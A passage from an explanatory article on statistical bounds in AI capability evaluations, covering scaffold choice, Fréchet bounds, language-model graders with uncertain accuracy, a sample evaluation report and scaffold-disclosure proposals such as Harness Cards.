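### Width that comes from the calculation

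Some bounds are wide only because the analyst discarded information. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example runs a second benchmark with the same scaffolds, and policy depends on the average of the two scores.

| Scaffold (invented data) | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 70% | 56% |
| B | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
| C | 66% | 50% | 58% |
| Range | 42% to 66% | 50% to 70% | 56% to 58% |

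The average is between 56% and 58% whichever scaffold a customer runs. Averaging the two ranges instead gives 46% to 68%, because this combines scores from different scaffolds, as separate probability boxes do. No single scaffold produces an average of 46% or 68%.

The 22-point range includes the 60% threshold and the 2-point range doesn't, so the method of calculation can determine whether the result looks inconclusive. Unlike in the earlier case, more tasks would help here, because most of the uncertainty left after the correct calculation is sampling error. With 200 tasks per benchmark, the 95% interval for C's average extends to about 63%, but with 2,000 it would stop at 59.5%.

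The wider range is correct if customers can change scaffold between kinds of task. A company that used C for the first kind of task and A for the second would average 68%. An evaluator should therefore say whether the bounds assume one scaffold throughout.

A similar loss occurs when an analyst knows how often two things happen but not how often they happen together. Suppose, in another invented case, that an attack has two stages, and a model can complete the first against 70% of targets and the second against 80%. If success at one stage is independent of success at the other, it can complete both against 56%. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds for two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ are

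$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le P(\text{both}) \le \min(a,b),$$

which gives 50% to 70%. The model fails at the first stage against 30% of targets and at the second against 20%. If these are all different targets, it fails somewhere against 50% and succeeds against the other 50%. If every target that defeats it at the second stage also defeats it at the first, it succeeds against 70%. The same formula gives the limits of 16 and 84 on the number of tasks that the model in the main example solves with both A and C.

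Independence is usually a poor assumption here, because a target that is easy at one stage is often easy at the other. If the analyst assumes only that success at one stage doesn't make success at the other less likely, the lower bound rises to 56% and the upper bound stays at 70%. A tester who recorded both results for every target wouldn't need bounds, because they could count the exact share of tested targets that succeeded at both stages.

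### When another model marks the answers

So far we have taken the marks as correct. That is reasonable when a program checks the answer, but evaluators often use a language model to decide whether an output is toxic, false or unsafe. To reduce errors, they may ask it the same question several times in different words. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, without further assumptions, these repeated answers may provide no information about the true rate.

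Let $\theta$ be the share of outputs that really are toxic. If $f_1(r)$ is the probability that a toxic output receives the pattern of answers $r$, and $f_0(r)$ the probability that a harmless one does, the evaluator observes

$$P(r) = (1-\theta)f_0(r) + \theta f_1(r).$$

The answers are consistent with a marker that responds to toxic and harmless outputs in exactly the same way. In that case $f_0$ and $f_1$ both equal $P$, the equation holds for every $\theta$, and the toxic share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming that toxic outputs get at least as many "toxic" answers as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. Marking more outputs doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that a 95% confidence interval that makes no assumption about the marker's errors has to cover the whole range at least nine times out of ten.

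What does help is outside evidence about the marker's accuracy, for example from outputs that experts have also judged. Suppose the marker flags at least a share $a$ of toxic outputs and clears at least a share $b$ of harmless ones. If it flags a share $m$ of all outputs, then

$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{m}{a},$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because the flags on toxic outputs alone make up at least $a\theta$ of the total. The lower limit comes from supposing that the marker flags every toxic output and as many harmless ones as its accuracy allows.

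Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 responses, 65.0% of which experts had found toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all 1,000, including 79.5% of the toxic responses, and cleared 87.1% of the harmless ones. These rates put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 also marked the responses, but they were less accurate and didn't narrow the bounds further.

| Information used | Bounds on the toxic share |
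|---|---|
| Number of models that flagged each response | 34.8% to 73.1% |
| Which models flagged each response | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| Which models flagged each response, allowing for sampling error in their accuracy | 46.8% to 74.4% |

Storing only the number of flags nearly doubles the width, because it mixes GPT-4's answers with those of Claude-2, which caught only 34.5% of the toxic responses. Better record-keeping would have avoided this extra width, as well as the extra width that comes from averaging two ranges.

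If GPT-4's accuracy were known exactly, and not just from below, the bounds would collapse to a single value, $\theta$ = 65.0%. This necessarily matches the rate in the 1,000 responses, because the accuracy figures come from those same responses. The match doesn't show whether GPT-4 is equally accurate on other outputs. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, where only the number of flags was known, the reported bounds were 55.4% to 100%.

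Even that lower bound is doubtful. The three models unanimously flagged 44.4% of the larger set, but in the set with expert judgements they unanimously flagged only 26.2% of toxic responses and 4.3% of harmless ones. No mix of toxic and harmless responses could produce 44.4% at those rates, so the models must have behaved differently on the larger set. The bounds still hold if they flagged a larger share of the toxic responses there, but 55.4% is too high if they flagged a larger share of the harmless ones.

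Suppose a language model had marked C's solutions in the main example and judged 132 of them correct. If the model accepts at least 90% of correct solutions and rejects at least 90% of wrong ones, C's true success rate on these tasks is between 62% and 73%. If both figures are 80%, the bounds are 57.5% and 82.5%, which include the threshold. The lower bound reaches 60% only if the model rejects at least 85% of wrong solutions. Asking the model about each solution ten times can't establish that rejection rate, but people could estimate it by checking a random sample of the model's marks.

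### A model report

An evaluator can put the scores, bounds and assumptions into a short table. The example report below uses the invented data and adds assumptions cumulatively, starting with the easiest to defend.

| Part of the report | Entry (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Question and threshold | How likely is the model to solve more than 60% of tasks like these with the scaffold a randomly chosen deployment runs? |
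| Scores | A: 84 of 200 tasks (42%). B: 110 of 200 (55%). C: 132 of 200 (66%). A program marked every task. |
| Choice of configurations | The evaluator took all three scaffolds from the developer's documentation before seeing any scores, and used one prompt and the default settings. |
| Bounds on the score | 42% to 66%, or 35% to 73% with sampling error |
| Chance of exceeding 60% if deployments use only A, B or C | 0 to 0.96 |
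| Also assuming that nobody uses A, which the developer has withdrawn | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| Also assuming that at least half use C, as 60 of 100 randomly sampled deployments confirmed | 0.52 to 0.96 |

Readers can stop at the first assumption they don't believe and use the bounds from the row above. The report doesn't recommend a decision, because the evaluator doesn't know every reader's break-even probability. A reader with a break-even probability of 0.2 would add the safeguard if they accept all the assumptions, and one who doubts the sample of deployments would know to investigate that sample.

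The evaluator should also publish the result for each task with each scaffold, so that readers can see how much the solved tasks overlap.

Evaluators often leave out this kind of detail. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined one version of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI evaluations, and tried to reconstruct a past conclusion for each of 124 evaluations. For 110 of them, the necessary evidence was missing. The most common problems were missing records linking the evidence to the original result (47 cases) and missing results for the systems being compared (35). Most of the collection's code could presumably still run, but a new run produces new data and can't confirm what an earlier one found. These counts come from a single snapshot, judged by the paper's own standard of evidence, so they may not be typical of AI evaluation in general.

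Where the evidence was available, Qin and Tong recalculated the conclusions under several defensible scoring rules. For example, on AgentDojo, which measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed, the published rule gives success rates of 1.1% against Claude 3.5, 20.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Another rule, which they consider disputed, gives 1.3%, 32.0% and 19.7%. Claude is the most resistant under all five rules they tried, but the order of the other two depends on the rule. Qin and Tong report the results for the rules they accept separately from those for the wider set, much as the model report separates its assumptions, so a reader can keep the conclusion about Claude without settling the dispute about the other two.

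Current proposals for disclosing scaffolds are more detailed in some ways and less in others. Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a Harness Card, which has seven headings:

- **Execution:** where the system runs, with its time and step limits.
- **Tool:** the tools available and how the scaffold reports errors.
- **Context:** how much text the model receives and how the scaffold shortens it.
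- **Scheduling:** when the system retries, delegates or stops.
- **Observability:** which records testers keep.
- **Verification:** how the scaffold checks the model's work.
- **Governance:** what the system has permission to do.

The model report needs a card like this for each scaffold, since "C solved 132 tasks" is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what C is. But the card doesn't record why the evaluator chose a scaffold, who uses it or which threshold matters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing a scaffold that favours their preferred result.

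They also recommend testing at least two models with at least two scaffolds each, and reporting how much the scores vary with the model and with the scaffold. Their test used three models and three scaffolds, with two runs on 100 software tasks. The scaffolds ranged from a minimal one to one that checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range | Range without the minimal scaffold |
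|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points | 9.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points | 1.5 points |

Zhang and colleagues report that the variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio reflects the choice of models and scaffolds as much as it reflects AI agents in general, because the researchers picked models with nearly equal coding scores and scaffolds that differed a lot. They also found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. But with 100 tasks, a score has a standard error of up to 5 points, and no two models using the same scaffold differed by more than 5 points, so many of the reversals may be noise. The gain from the minimal to the full scaffold is better supported, because it appeared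 for all three models in both runs.

Bounds require less of these data than the variance ratio does. If the threshold were 60%, all three models' ranges would include it. Assuming that nobody would deploy the minimal scaffold narrows every range, but each still includes 60%. All three models score above 60% with the full scaffold, though Kimi K2.6 does so by only half a point, so a reader would need to know whether customers use that scaffold.

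Testing several scaffolds cost only about $216 in this case, or 12 cents for each of the 1,800 attempts. Most of the tasks would take a person less than an hour, and a similar grid of longer tasks would cost more.
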